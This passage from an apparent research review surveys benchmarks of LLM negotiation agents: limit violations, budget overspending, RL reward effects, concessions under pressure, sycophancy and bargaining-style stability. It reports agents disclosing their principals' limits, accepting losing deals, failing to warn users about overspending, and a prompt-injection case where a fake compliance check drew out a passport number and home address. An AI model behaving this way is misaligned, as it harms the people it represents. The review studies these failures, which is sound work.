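The 200 items with no possible deal were a harder test, because any agreement on them hurt at least one side. Buyers paid too much in at most 0.4 per cent of these negotiations. Sellers went below their limits in 2.3 per cent with GPT-4.1, 1.9 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.7 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.6 per cent with DeepSeek-V3 and none with o3.

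GPT-4.1 made all of its bad sales to o3. Its average of 2.3 per cent is 23 bad sales in 1,000 negotiations, 200 with each of the five buyers, and its rate of 11.5 per cent with o3 is 23 in 200. It therefore made none in its 800 negotiations with the other buyers. Gemini 2.5 Flash also made all 19 of its bad sales to o3.

A violation rate therefore depends on both agents, and a low one may only mean that the opponents were undemanding. Bergemann and colleagues think o3 pressured the weaker sellers into these deals, though they did not vary its tactics to check. The opponent also mattered in Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations. The three strongest models they tested never signed a loss-making contract when bargaining with copies of themselves, but they signed three in 1,440 negotiations with each other, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller.

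### Offers beyond the limit and explicit exits

In TERMS-Bench, every model negotiated against the same program, which never offers or accepts a price beyond its own limit. If a model reached an agreement in any of the 600 negotiations where no price suited both sides, it had therefore accepted a deal worse than walking away. Only one of the 13 models, Qwen3.6-Plus, did this, and only once. None of the 11 models that Zhang and colleagues tested in negotiations over Amazon products made such an agreement.

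These zeros are weaker evidence than they look. A model with no errors in 600 tries could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.5 per cent, or 50 bad deals in 10,000 negotiations. The opponent was also milder than o3. Its messages were sometimes hostile, but they only put its decisions into words, so it could not tailor its arguments to the agent's weaknesses.

Zhang and colleagues also count near misses. Suppose the camera's seller, with a limit of 100, offers to sell for 95 to a buyer who can pay at most 90. The buyer refuses and no harm is done, but another buyer might have accepted. They record this as a critical violation. The category also includes prices outside the range that the rules allow and invalid moves, such as accepting before the other side has made an offer. These are the models with the most:

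| Model | Negotiations with a critical violation, of 1,800 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 37 | 2.06% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 1.50% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24 | 1.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 | 0.61% |

Gemma 4 31B and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro made one error each, and the other seven models made none. The total combines three kinds of error, so it is an upper bound on how often a model went past its limit. In the negotiations where no deal was possible, Qwen3.6-Plus's errors hurt its result only once.

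The explicit exit rate is the share of no-deal negotiations that the agent itself ends by rejecting. It varied across models independently of how often they broke their limits. A low exit rate is a less serious fault than breaking limits, since it wastes time rather than money, but it means the agent relies on the other side or the time limit to end negotiations it should have ended itself.

A model can have a low violation rate because it rarely agrees to deals. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini had no violations of any kind but missed almost half of the worthwhile deals. A violation rate should always be reported with the share of feasible deals the model closed.

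### Overspending a user's budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI buyers accept deals worse than walking away. Nine models bought and sold 50 real products, including electronics, cars and houses, with each model negotiating against every model, including itself. The buyer's prompt gave a budget and one line telling the buyer to accept only deals within it. The seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

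Each product came with five budgets, from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget no deal was possible without one side breaking its limit. These are the overall rates:

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below wholesale cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
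| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

Buyers went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, so the users most likely to be harmed are those with the least money. Most sellers also did worst at the lowest budget, where Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss in almost 18.5 per cent of cases. As a seller, o4-mini sold at a loss only at that budget, and only occasionally.

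As a buyer, o3 overspent in 2.73 per cent of cases in Zhu and colleagues' study, but it paid too much in only one of its 1,000 no-deal negotiations in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. The prompts probably explain some of the difference, since Zhu and colleagues' prompt had one line about the budget, while Bergemann and colleagues' required a check before every decision. The measurement may explain some too. Bergemann and colleagues' agents had to accept through a formal command, whereas Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the conversation and judge whether the buyer had agreed, and at what price. If GPT-4o mistook a polite message for acceptance, the buyer would appear to have overspent.

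Staying within a budget does not guarantee a good deal, because a budget is not always a reservation value. Suppose the camera's buyer gives its agent 170 to spend, although a shop sells the same camera for 140. Paying 150 is within the budget but worse than walking away. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the listed retail price. In the conversations they read, the seller often asked early on for the buyer's budget. The buyer revealed it, despite an instruction not to unless necessary, and the seller then priced up to that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay. Checking the price against the budget would not have prevented these purchases, because the agent needed to notice that its real limit was the retail price.

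Research on budgets outside bargaining points to a related weakness. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to estimate, partway through a task, how much more of their budget they would need. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of warning the user. More capable agents were only slightly better, with a correlation of about 0.35 between ability and budget awareness.

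### When the agent has to calculate its limit

GPT-4o-mini took part in several of these experiments, and its record depends heavily on where the limit came from:

| Experiment | What the agent knew | GPT-4o-mini's violations |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, price bargaining | Its limit | None in 1,800 negotiations |
| Zhu and colleagues, as buyer | Its budget | 0.36% |
| Zhu and colleagues, as seller | Its wholesale cost | 1.79% |
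| Zhang and colleagues, commercial version | Resale value, costs and quantity | 32.6% of closed deals lost money |
| Liang and Xu | Costs, retail price and likely demand | 36.2% of contracts lost money for one side |

The opponents and scoring differ, so small gaps in this table mean little. But the jump from under 2 per cent to over 30 per cent is too large to dismiss, and it occurs where the agent has to do the calculation.

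In Zhang and colleagues' commercial version, a merchant who buys *n* units at price *p* makes a profit of *n*(*v* − *p* − *c*) − *h*, where *v* is the resale value of a unit, *c* is the cost of handling it and *h* is a fixed overhead. Walking away earns *o*, so the highest price worth paying is *v* − *c* − (*h* + *o*)/*n*. With ten units, a resale value of 200, a handling cost of 20, an overhead of 300 and 100 from walking away, that limit is 140. At 145 the merchant still makes a profit of 50, but walking away would have earned 100. GPT-4o-mini's 32.6 per cent rate of loss-making deals leaves out deals like this, so it probably understates how often the model should have refused. The model was also too cautious, walking away from 66 per cent of the scenarios.

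Liang and Xu's buyers had a harder calculation than the sellers because they did not know how many units they would sell. Suppose a buyer orders 40 units to sell at 60 each, and demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. Average sales are only about 36, because some units go unsold when demand is low and the buyer runs out when demand is high. The order is therefore worth about 2,160 to the buyer, not the 2,400 that 40 × 60 gives. A buyer that values the order at 2,400 and pays 2,300 expects to gain 100 but loses about 140 on average. The seller only has to multiply 40 units by a unit cost of 30.

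In this experiment, buyers signed loss-making contracts in 5.1 per cent of cases and sellers in 1.4 per cent. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, where both sides simply had a price, sellers did so more often than buyers. This reversal and the difference between models both fit an explanation based on arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that do not reason step by step before answering, had rates of 36.2 and 20.0 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model in the same lowest tier, had a rate of 2.9 per cent, and the six stronger models were at or near zero.

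The evidence that miscalculation causes these deals is still indirect. Liang and Xu attribute 79 per cent of the loss-making contracts to miscalculated revenue and 21 per cent to miscalculated cost, but these are just the shares in which the buyer (109 of 138) and the seller (29 of 138) lost money. They acknowledge that an agent may have calculated correctly and then failed to apply the rule. Difficult arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, because about half of Qwen2.5-14B's loss-making contracts lost money for the seller, whose calculation was a single multiplication. The two non-reasoning models are also the oldest in the experiment, so they may perform worse for other reasons.

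### Forgetting the limit

An agent could also lose track of its limit during a long conversation, but none of these experiments tests this directly. Liang and Xu suggest that every extra round is another chance for an error, but their negotiations averaged three rounds, and the strongest models bargained longest and made the fewest errors. Bergemann and colleagues stopped after ten rounds. They also told agents to recall the limit at each check, which would hide much of any tendency to forget.

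To test this directly, researchers could tell half the agents their limit once and repeat it to the others at every turn, in negotiations of 5, 20 and 50 rounds. If only the first group made more errors as the rounds went on, forgetting would be the cause. If both groups did, the length of the negotiation would be causing errors in some other way.

### Rewards for closing deals

Bergemann and colleagues tested the effect of training on two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In the first stage, the models learned to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. In the second, they bargained with GPT-4.1 and were trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. After each stage, the researchers tested them on 400 negotiations where no deal was possible, against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which the models had not faced in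 training.

| Share of no-deal negotiations in which the 8B seller sold below its limit | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against GPT-4.1 | 4.00% | 0.50% | 4.00% |
| Against o3-mini | 4.00% | 0.25% | 6.50% |

Imitation learning nearly eliminated deals worse than walking away, but reinforcement learning brought them back. Against o3-mini, they rose from 1 in 400 to 26 in 400, an increase far too large to be chance. It is less certain that 26 is a real increase over the original 16.

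The researchers attribute the reversal to the reward, which had one part for issuing valid commands, one for consistency, such as not accepting an offer worse than one the agent had already refused, and one for the outcome. The outcome part was the agent's share of the surplus if it made a deal within its limit, and zero otherwise. If the camera's seller sold at 120 to a buyer who could pay 140, it earned 0.5 for the price, but it earned nothing for either walking away or selling at 95, below its limit. The training rewarded closing deals in general and never penalized a bad deal more than no deal.

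If a bad deal scores zero, the same as no deal, a model that sometimes misjudges its own limit always does better on average by accepting. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that an offer is within its limit and would score 0.1 if so. Accepting scores 0.08 on average, and refusing scores zero. If a bad deal scored −1 instead, accepting would score −0.12 on average, and the model should accept only when it is more than about 91 per cent sure. Bergemann and colleagues propose such a penalty but did not test it.

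The larger, 14B seller did not have this problem, breaking its limit in at most 0.25 per cent of no-deal negotiations at every stage. Its bargaining became much firmer and then softened again. Against GPT-4.1 it closed 97.3 per cent of worthwhile deals before training, 49.3 per cent after imitation and 99.0 per cent after reinforcement. Size may not explain the difference between the two models, since the researchers adjusted all of the 8B model's parameters during reinforcement but less than 1 per cent of the 14B model's.

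Reinforcement learning can also produce sellers that refuse to sell below cost. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) includes a transcript in which a trained seller faced three buyers who were all bidding below its cost. The seller held out for its list price of $34.99, then sold for $32.50, still above cost, to the buyer with the largest budget. One transcript isn't enough to estimate a violation rate, and this seller could turn to another buyer, an advantage the Qwen models lacked.

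## How can strategic compromise be told from caving in to pressure?

An agent can stay within its limit and still give money away. Suppose the camera's seller, whose limit is 100, lowers its asking price from 135 to 125 while the buyer is bidding 115. The concession rate for this step is 0.29 (10 of the 35 the seller could concede), whatever the seller's reason. But whether the step was good bargaining or a mistake depends on that reason.

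### Three reasons for the same concession

A seller that lowers its price for a camera from 135 to 125 may have made a trade, offering the lower price on condition that the buyer collects the camera today, which saves the seller postage. It may have learned something, because the buyer sent a link to a shop that sells the same camera for 128. Or it may have capitulated, apologising and cutting the price after the buyer called 135 an insult.

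Researchers can tell these apart by replaying the negotiation from the same point with one thing changed:

| Question | What the researchers change | What the seller then does |
|---|---|---|
| What did the seller ask for in return? | The buyer refuses to collect the camera | A seller who was trading withdraws the 125 |
| Did the buyer reveal anything new? | The link leads to a different camera | A seller who was following the evidence stays near 135 |
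| Would the seller have conceded if only the wording had changed? | The buyer makes the same bid politely | A seller who was capitulating concedes less |

The seller's words alone don't show whether it compromised strategically or caved in, because it can cave in and attach a condition to save face. If it offers a price of 125 on the condition that the buyer collects the camera, then keeps that price after the buyer refuses, the condition meant little.

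A seller may also concede with nothing in return and no new evidence because it planned to start high and come down, so the wording test needs a baseline. Suppose researchers replay the moment 100 times with a neutral message and 100 times with the buyer's insulted message, and the seller's next ask averages 131 in the neutral replays and 126 in the others. The seller would have come down by 4 anyway, and the pressure lowered its ask by another 5, an eighth of the surplus. If its asks vary by about 6 from one replay to the next, the difference of 5 is uncertain by less than 2 either way. The researchers should also run each replay to the end, because the seller might recover the 5 later.

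### Changing the words and nothing else

If two language models bargain freely, an angry buyer may also bid lower, so the seller's concession could be a response to the anger or to the lower bid. The cleanest way to separate the two is to have a program set the buyer's prices by fixed rules, while a language model or a template supplies only the wording. The program's later bids may still depend on the seller's offers, but any difference between the angry and neutral conditions then starts with the wording.

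The new wording must also keep the facts the same. "Another seller will take 115" is a claim about the buyer's outside option, and a sensible seller gives it some weight even without proof. Tone can be informative too. If hostile buyers in some market concede less, a seller should take hostility into account. Reacting to tone is clearly a mistake only if the tone predicts nothing, or if the agent would have done better by ignoring it.

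### When the other side's tone reveals its stance

TERMS-Bench, the benchmark with a scripted partner, can show whether agents profit from informative language. Four of the partner program's six versions form two pairs. Both versions in a pair set prices by the same rules, but one sends messages that reflect its hidden stance and the other sends noncommittal ones. Knowing the stance is useful because a conciliatory partner is more likely to accept an offer from an agent that holds firm. An aggressive partner is less likely to accept such an offer, and it also concedes less to an agent that gives way quickly. An agent that understands the messages should therefore earn more when they reveal the stance.

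All 13 language models earned a lower surplus score against the revealing versions than against the noncommittal ones. Zhang and colleagues call this difference the cue penalty. They give its range as 0.009 to 0.063, but their detailed results show a penalty of 0.072 for GPT-5.5. On the camera, which has a surplus of 40, the penalties amount to between about 0.4 and 2.9. For four of the models, the penalty is small enough that it could be due to chance.

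Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages lead agents to concede too much and that pressure makes them brittle. The penalty averages over all three stances, so it can't show either effect separately. Language may not cause all of it either. The three programs that concede at a fixed rate ignore messages, so their penalty should be close to zero. The same formula gives 0.002 for the 30 per cent program, but 0.039 for the 10 per cent program and 0.033 for the 1 per cent program, compared with a median of 0.044 for the language models.

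The most likely cause is the random draw of negotiations. Every bargainer faced the same set, so if the cases drawn for the revealing versions happened to be harder, all 13 models would have done worse there for a reason unrelated to wording. The agreement among the models is then weaker evidence of a wording effect than it looks. In the version with Amazon products, which used a new draw of cases, the penalty shrank for all 11 models tested and disappeared for three. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute this to a public reference price, which they suggest made the agents less sensitive to what the partner wrote.

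A better test of language is to remove it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 play the same 720 negotiations with and without the partner's messages, and gave it more and more information about the partner:

| What GPT-5 knew about the partner | Score with messages | Score without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beforehand | 0.522 | 0.558 |
| The rules the program follows | 0.572 | 0.610 |
| The rules and which version it faced | 0.585 | 0.608 |
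| Also its urgency and stance | 0.615 | 0.636 |
| Also its limit | 0.967 | 0.967 |

Each gap is small, but GPT-5 did worse with messages in every row except the last. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker bargainer, did slightly better with messages in the first four rows. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-4o-mini all scored higher without messages, though only Grok's gain was clearly more than chance.

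Sycophancy, a habit of agreeing with people to please them, could produce these losses, but so could poor use of information. Friendly or hostile messages led to losses for GPT-5 only when it had to guess how far it could push, not when it knew its partner's limit. This fits poor use of information better, because if GPT-5 were conceding to please its partner, it should also have lost something when it knew the limit, by offering more generous terms than it needed to. However, making an offer just inside a known limit is also a much easier task.

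Zhang and colleagues found other signs that agents make poor use of information. In each round they gave some agents the exact probabilities of the partner's possible limits, urgencies and stances, calculated from the program's rules. This closed 18 per cent of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the best possible strategy, but only 1 per cent for Opus 4.7, and it made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. GPT-4o-mini still scored only 0.18 when its prompt stated the partner's limit.

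### Pressure in words and pressure in prices

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests the effects of wording and economic pressure separately. In its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, an agent acts for a simulated person in a refund dispute, a rent negotiation or the sale of a used item, against a scripted counterpart. The person sets a limit and a more favourable threshold at which the agent may accept on its own. For offers between the two, the agent has to ask first. Liu tested 17 open-weight models in 205 situations and repeated each situation with seven tactics. Four change only the counterpart's language, two change how it bargains, and the last is a cooperative control.

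The main score is faithful success. An agent achieves it by committing no breach and reaching an agreement within its instructions, or by ending without an agreement if its instructions allow none. A breach means accepting terms worse than the person's limit, taking a step that needed approval without asking, or revealing the person's private facts, weaknesses or limit. A separate surplus score runs from 0 for a deal exactly at the limit to 1 for the best deal a faithful agent could reach.

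With the cooperative counterpart, the models averaged 38 per cent faithful success. The table shows how each tactic changed this and the share of negotiations with a breach, in percentage points:

| Tactic | What it changes | Faithful success | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| False urgency: an offer that supposedly expires soon | Words | 0 | +1 |
| False authority: an invented law or policy | Words | +1 | 0 |
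| A pretext for requesting private information | Words | −3 | +4 |
| An instruction planted in the message | Words | −12 | +16 |
| Lowball opening and slow concessions | Prices | −7 | +6 |
| Stonewalling | Bargaining behaviour | −9 | +3 |

The agents resisted arguments far better than text posing as orders. False urgency and false authority had no detectable effect, while the largest effect came from a change of wording. In one case, the counterpart's message included a fake automated compliance check that demanded a passport number and home address, and Gemma 4 12B supplied both. This is prompt injection, in which text from an outsider poses as an instruction the agent should follow.

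The losses to the economic tactics aren't all capitulation either. Under stonewalling, an institution ignored the agent's evidence until the agent escalated the complaint, which agents did in only 56 per cent of these negotiations. Faithful success fell by 9 points, while breaches rose by only 3, which could be chance. Most of the loss seems to come from agents that missed a good outcome, and an agent that leaves a refund desk without escalating has given up rather than conceded. Under the lowball tactic, breaches rose almost as much as success fell, which looks more like giving in. But the counterpart also conceded more slowly, which makes a good deal harder to reach in ten turns.

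Faithful success measures whether agents keep their duties, and it can miss soft bargaining. A permitted deal counts in full whether it is one dollar better than the limit or the best deal available. An agent that accepted a poor but permitted offer because of a false deadline would still score a success. Liu's null result for urgency is therefore compatible with Sehgal and colleagues' finding that a repeated reminder to act with urgency made agents much more willing to settle. The surplus scores show how much room there was for soft deals. The best model averaged 0.32, while a rule-based agent that asked for approval and never revealed its limit averaged 0.70.

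Agents made some concessions without any pressure. Depending on the model, they told the counterpart the person's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, and no tactic changed the average by more than 3 points. In one negotiation, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. Gemma 4 26B replied that its client would settle for $165 but would complain to the state regulator unless they agreed on at least $145. They settled at $145 because the counterpart is programmed to offer exactly the limit once it knows it. Current language models often fail to exploit such a disclosure, so the scripted counterpart is harsher than many real ones would be. The agent gained nothing by stating its limit, but this was poor bargaining rather than capitulation because pressure didn't prompt the disclosure.

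### Concessions with nothing in return

The first question, what the agent asked for in return, is easiest to answer when a deal has several terms. Cosentino and colleagues had two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, down payment, delivery, model and warranty. They repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-R1. For each revised offer they calculated how far the agent moved towards what it believed the other side wanted:

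*c* = Σ max(0, *d* × Δ).

The sum covers the terms that the agent's written reasoning mentions as mattering to the other side. Δ is the change in the agent's offer on a term, as a fraction of the permitted range, and *d* is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of that term and −1 if less. The agent's own gain, *g*, is the average change in its favour on the terms it values most.

Suppose the seller cares most about price and down payment. It lowers the price by $3,000 within a range of $30,000, so Δ is −0.1 and *c* is 0.1. If nothing else changes, *g* is (−0.1 + 0)/2 = −0.05, and the seller has simply given something away. If the same offer also raises the down payment by a fifth of the down payment's range, *g* is (−0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.05, and the concession is part of a trade.

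In the experiment, when an agent's offer contained a concession, the agent's own gain was typically near zero or negative. Lack of information about the other side's priorities did not explain this. When only the seller had a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, on a scale where 0 is an agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

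A trade can also take several rounds, with the seller conceding in one message and the buyer in the next, and a score for single offers would miss it. This is the only way to trade when price is the only term, as with the camera. But the final contracts suggest that the sellers weren't compensated later either. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price differed by less than $1,000 on average from the price when the buyer gave way.

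Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to name a term it would give up and a term it wanted in return before every offer. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, this raised the share of negotiations without a deal from 13 to 20 per cent. The deals were also no more efficient. Their average distance from the nearest contract that neither side could improve without hurting the other was 0.058 with the requirement and 0.053 without it. In one transcript, each side proposed a sensible exchange, but the two proposals were incompatible. Asking for something in return is evidence that an agent is trading, but the trade can still be bad.

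These one-sided concessions don't look like general sycophancy, because the same model played both roles and only the sellers were accommodating. Sellers moved towards what they believed buyers wanted, while buyers moved away from what they believed sellers wanted. The model may instead have been playing a salesperson who looks after customers.

### Does preference training make agents give in?

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that assistants learn it in training. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the assistant to give answers with high predicted ratings. If people tend to rate agreement more highly than correction, the assistant learns to agree. Sharma and others found in 2023 that sycophancy was common among assistants trained this way, and traced it partly to the human ratings.

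Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, extend this explanation to bargaining. They suggest that a model trained to be broadly agreeable has an incentive to concede too early or to accept the other side's view of what is fair, a possible explanation separate from faulty reasoning. Their experiments use two models to compare free conversation, a structured protocol and a protocol with automatic checks. The experiments can't test this explanation because they don't compare models with different amounts of preference training.

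Training could also make agents concede too readily even if it doesn't reward them for pleasing people, because they may learn to concede in order to finish the task. Bergemann and colleagues used no human ratings in their reinforcement learning, yet their 8B seller went back to selling below its limit.

A direct test would take an open-weight model before and after preference training, teach both versions the same negotiation format, and have them bargain with the same scripted buyer, who sends neutral messages and then angry ones. If preference training causes capitulation, the switch to angry messages should increase the later version's concessions more than the earlier version's. If the later version concedes more by the same amount under both kinds of message, training has made it softer in general but not more sensitive to pressure. None of these experiments included that comparison.

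### Yielding to a user and yielding to an opponent

Most research on sycophancy studies a model's response to its own user. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight models 200 questions and then had a scripted user push a particular answer for three turns. The user simply repeated the answer, or added one of 12 kinds of pressure, such as an appeal to authority or a show of despair. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning. These are the shares of conversations in which a model that had not already endorsed the user's answer did so by the end:

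| What the user pushed | Models that gave in |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that one clue disproves | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that takes 4 to 16 clues to disprove | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The kind of pressure made little difference. Models gave in to plain repetition in 15.0 per cent of conversations, to fallacious arguments in 12.9 per cent and to emotional appeals in 13.2 per cent. Yang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results and measured how much its fit fell when they left out each factor. The full model's fit was 0.523, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average. Leaving out the type of task lowered the fit by 0.485, the language model by 0.139 and the tactic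 by 0.009. These figures depend partly on the design, since the tasks ranged from well-known facts to personal decisions while the tactics were 13 variations on one script. Still, the type of task mattered more than the language model, which is a reason not to treat a single sycophancy rate as a property of a model.

Much of the yielding on hard puzzles happened because the models couldn't reliably solve them. Models yielded in 3.5 per cent of conversations about hard puzzles they could reliably solve, and in 35.5 per cent of conversations about those they couldn't. At maximum reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all of the hard puzzles and never yielded on any of them.

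Bargaining involves both kinds of question. An agent can easily check an offer against a stated limit, and the models in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament rarely broke theirs. Whether to take 120 for the camera or hold out for 125 is more like a personal choice, because there is no answer to look up. If agents yield to opponents as they do to users, they would probably keep to their limits but give way easily within them. GPT-5's results in TERMS-Bench fit this, since the partner's messages stopped hurting its results once it knew how far the partner could go.

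But models may yield to users and to opponents for different reasons. The model is there to help the user, and endorsing a user's own decision is often reasonable. An opponent wants a worse deal for the person the agent represents, and the agent's instructions usually make that clear. TERMS-Bench included none of the eight models that Yang and colleagues tested, so the two sets of results can't be used to tell whether the models that yield most to users also yield most to opponents.

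Researchers could test this by sending an agent that is selling a camera the same message, "135 is too much, sell it for 125", once from its user and once from the buyer. The agent should follow the message as an instruction when it comes from its user, but treat it as an opening for a counteroffer when it comes from the buyer. An agent that drops to 125 in both cases is treating the buyer as its user. Some agents do seem to confuse the two. Depending on the model, Liu's agents obeyed between 5 and 57 per cent of the instructions planted in the other side's messages.

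## Is hard bargaining a stable trait of a model?

GPT-4.1 sold below its limit only when o3 was the buyer, and GPT-5 mostly did worse when its partner sent messages. A model's bargaining clearly changes with its circumstances, but hard bargaining could still be a stable trait, since a stubborn person also gives way sometimes, though less often than others in the same position.

### What would count as a trait

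Hard bargaining is a stable trait of a model if models keep roughly the same order, from softest to hardest, when researchers repeat the experiment or change, for example, the opponent, the role of buyer or seller, the goods, the language or the wording of the prompt. The scores themselves may change. For example, the order can stay the same even if every seller gets less from a patient buyer.

Suppose three models each sell the camera many times to three kinds of buyer. These are invented averages of the seller's share of the surplus, in per cent:

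| Seller | Patient buyer | Ordinary buyer | Hurried buyer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58 | 64 | 64 | 62 |
| Model B | 46 | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| Model C | 28 | 34 | 52 | 38 |
| Average | 44 | 50 | 56 | 50 |

The models' averages lie 12, 0 and 12 points from the overall average of 50. The mean of the squared distances is (144 + 0 + 144)/3 = 96, which is the variance due to the model. The same calculation on the buyers' averages gives a variance of 24 due to the situation. If the effects of model and buyer simply added, model C would get 38 + 6 = 44 from the hurried buyer, but it gets 52. Squaring these differences and averaging them over the nine combinations of model and buyer gives 16, the variance due to the interaction of model and situation. If single sales also vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 8, that adds a variance of 64 from run to run.

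| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 96 | 48% |
| Situation | 24 | 12% |
| Interaction | 16 | 8% |
| Noise | 64 | 32% |

The interaction between model and buyer is the main reason to doubt that hard bargaining is a stable trait. Model C is the softest seller with patient and ordinary buyers but is level with model B when the buyer is in a hurry, so it is soft only with some buyers. Noise can hide a trait but doesn't disprove it. With 100 sales per cell, the noise variance of each average falls from 64 to 0.64, and the model's share of the total variance rises to 70 per cent. The shares also depend on which models are compared. Adding a fourth model that gave everything away would raise the model's share, even if the other three bargained as before.

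### Thirteen models and six kinds of partner

TERMS-Bench is the best evidence for a trait so far, because every model faced the same negotiations with the same program. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each of the 13 models has a stable style. They sort the styles into five types by the path of the model's offers and by two numbers:

| Type | Models | Deals that the partner accepted | Surplus share in deals |
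|---|---|---|---|
| Opens high and holds | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% or more | 0.64 or more |
| Balanced | Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 | 69–76% | 0.60–0.65 |
| Opens high and concedes | Grok 4.20, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 78% or more | below 0.65 |
| Accepts | GPT-5.4 | below 69% | below 0.55 |
| Refuses | GPT-4o-mini | below 40% | no cut-off |

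Zhang and colleagues define the third column as the share of negotiations that end when the model accepts, but their counts match it only if it is the share of deals in which the partner accepted the model's offer. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, accepted the partner's offer in 13 per cent of negotiations, and the partner accepted its offer in 52 per cent, so the partner accepted in about 80 per cent of the deals.

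They report that a model's bargaining style varies much less across the six kinds of partner than styles vary between models, and that no model changes type. The claim about types is weaker than it sounds, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B belong to different types despite having the same surplus share (0.641) and nearly the same partner acceptance. Models that open high and hold firm also got a share as low as 0.60 in their deals with the adversarial partner, which is below the cut-off for their type. The types can be stable only if they depend more on the sequence of offers than on surplus share and partner acceptance.

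Splitting the variance in scores tests whether hard bargaining is stable without sorting models into types. Zhang and colleagues report scores for each kind of partner separately for ten of the models, nine of which are strong bargainers. Among these nine, the model accounts for about 62 per cent of the variance in average scores, the kind of partner for 32 per cent, and interaction and noise together for 6 per cent. Because each average covers 200 negotiations, chance alone would produce about that 6 per cent, so there is little sign that particular models do especially well with particular partners. GLM-5.1 ranked first of the nine with every kind of partner, and either GPT-5.4 or Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ranked last. All nine scored lowest with the adversarial partner, but their ranking stayed much the same.

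The tenth model, GPT-4o-mini, scored below 0.24 with every partner. Including it raises the share of variance explained by the model from 62 to 92 per cent. A claim that "the model explains most of the variance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models were tested.

### Goods, hard cases and roles

The ranking was also similar with prices from a real catalogue (rank correlation 0.90, as reported earlier). Real prices made the test harder because the zone of possible agreement typically covered only about 1 per cent of the permitted price range, compared with 25 per cent in the original version, so a model had to use the product's usual price to find it. Scores changed much more than ranks, although GLM-5.1 fell from second place to fifth. Qwen3.6-Plus lost 0.112 and Kimi K2.6 lost 0.099, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.032.

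The ranking of models is less stable in hard negotiations. Zhang and colleagues divided the negotiations into five groups by difficulty. The rankings in the four easier groups correlated with the overall ranking at 0.92 to 0.96, but the ranking in the hardest group correlated at 0.62. In that group, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B took the top two places, GLM-5.1 dropped from second to ninth, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first to fifth, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.78 in the easiest group. A company whose deals usually leave little room for agreement could choose the wrong model by relying on the overall ranking.

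The models' rankings also change somewhat between the buyer and seller roles. Twelve of the 13 got a larger share of the surplus in their deals as sellers than as buyers, and GPT-4o-mini did better as a buyer. The gap was 0.136 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.014 for Grok 4.20. But sellers closed fewer deals. GLM-5.1, for example, closed every feasible deal as a buyer and 90 per cent as a seller. With missed deals counted as zero, Claude Opus 4.7 ranks second as a seller and sixth as a buyer, and GPT-5.5 ranks sixth and tenth. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two roles is about 0.83. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether sellers get more because models have learned from text that sellers ask for a lot, or because the permitted price range leaves sellers more room.

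How stable a model looks also depends on the measure. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 conceded more slowly than any other buyer and faster than any other seller, yet it took the largest share of the surplus in both roles. Judged by concession rate, o3 was the toughest buyer and the softest seller, even though its results were stable across roles.

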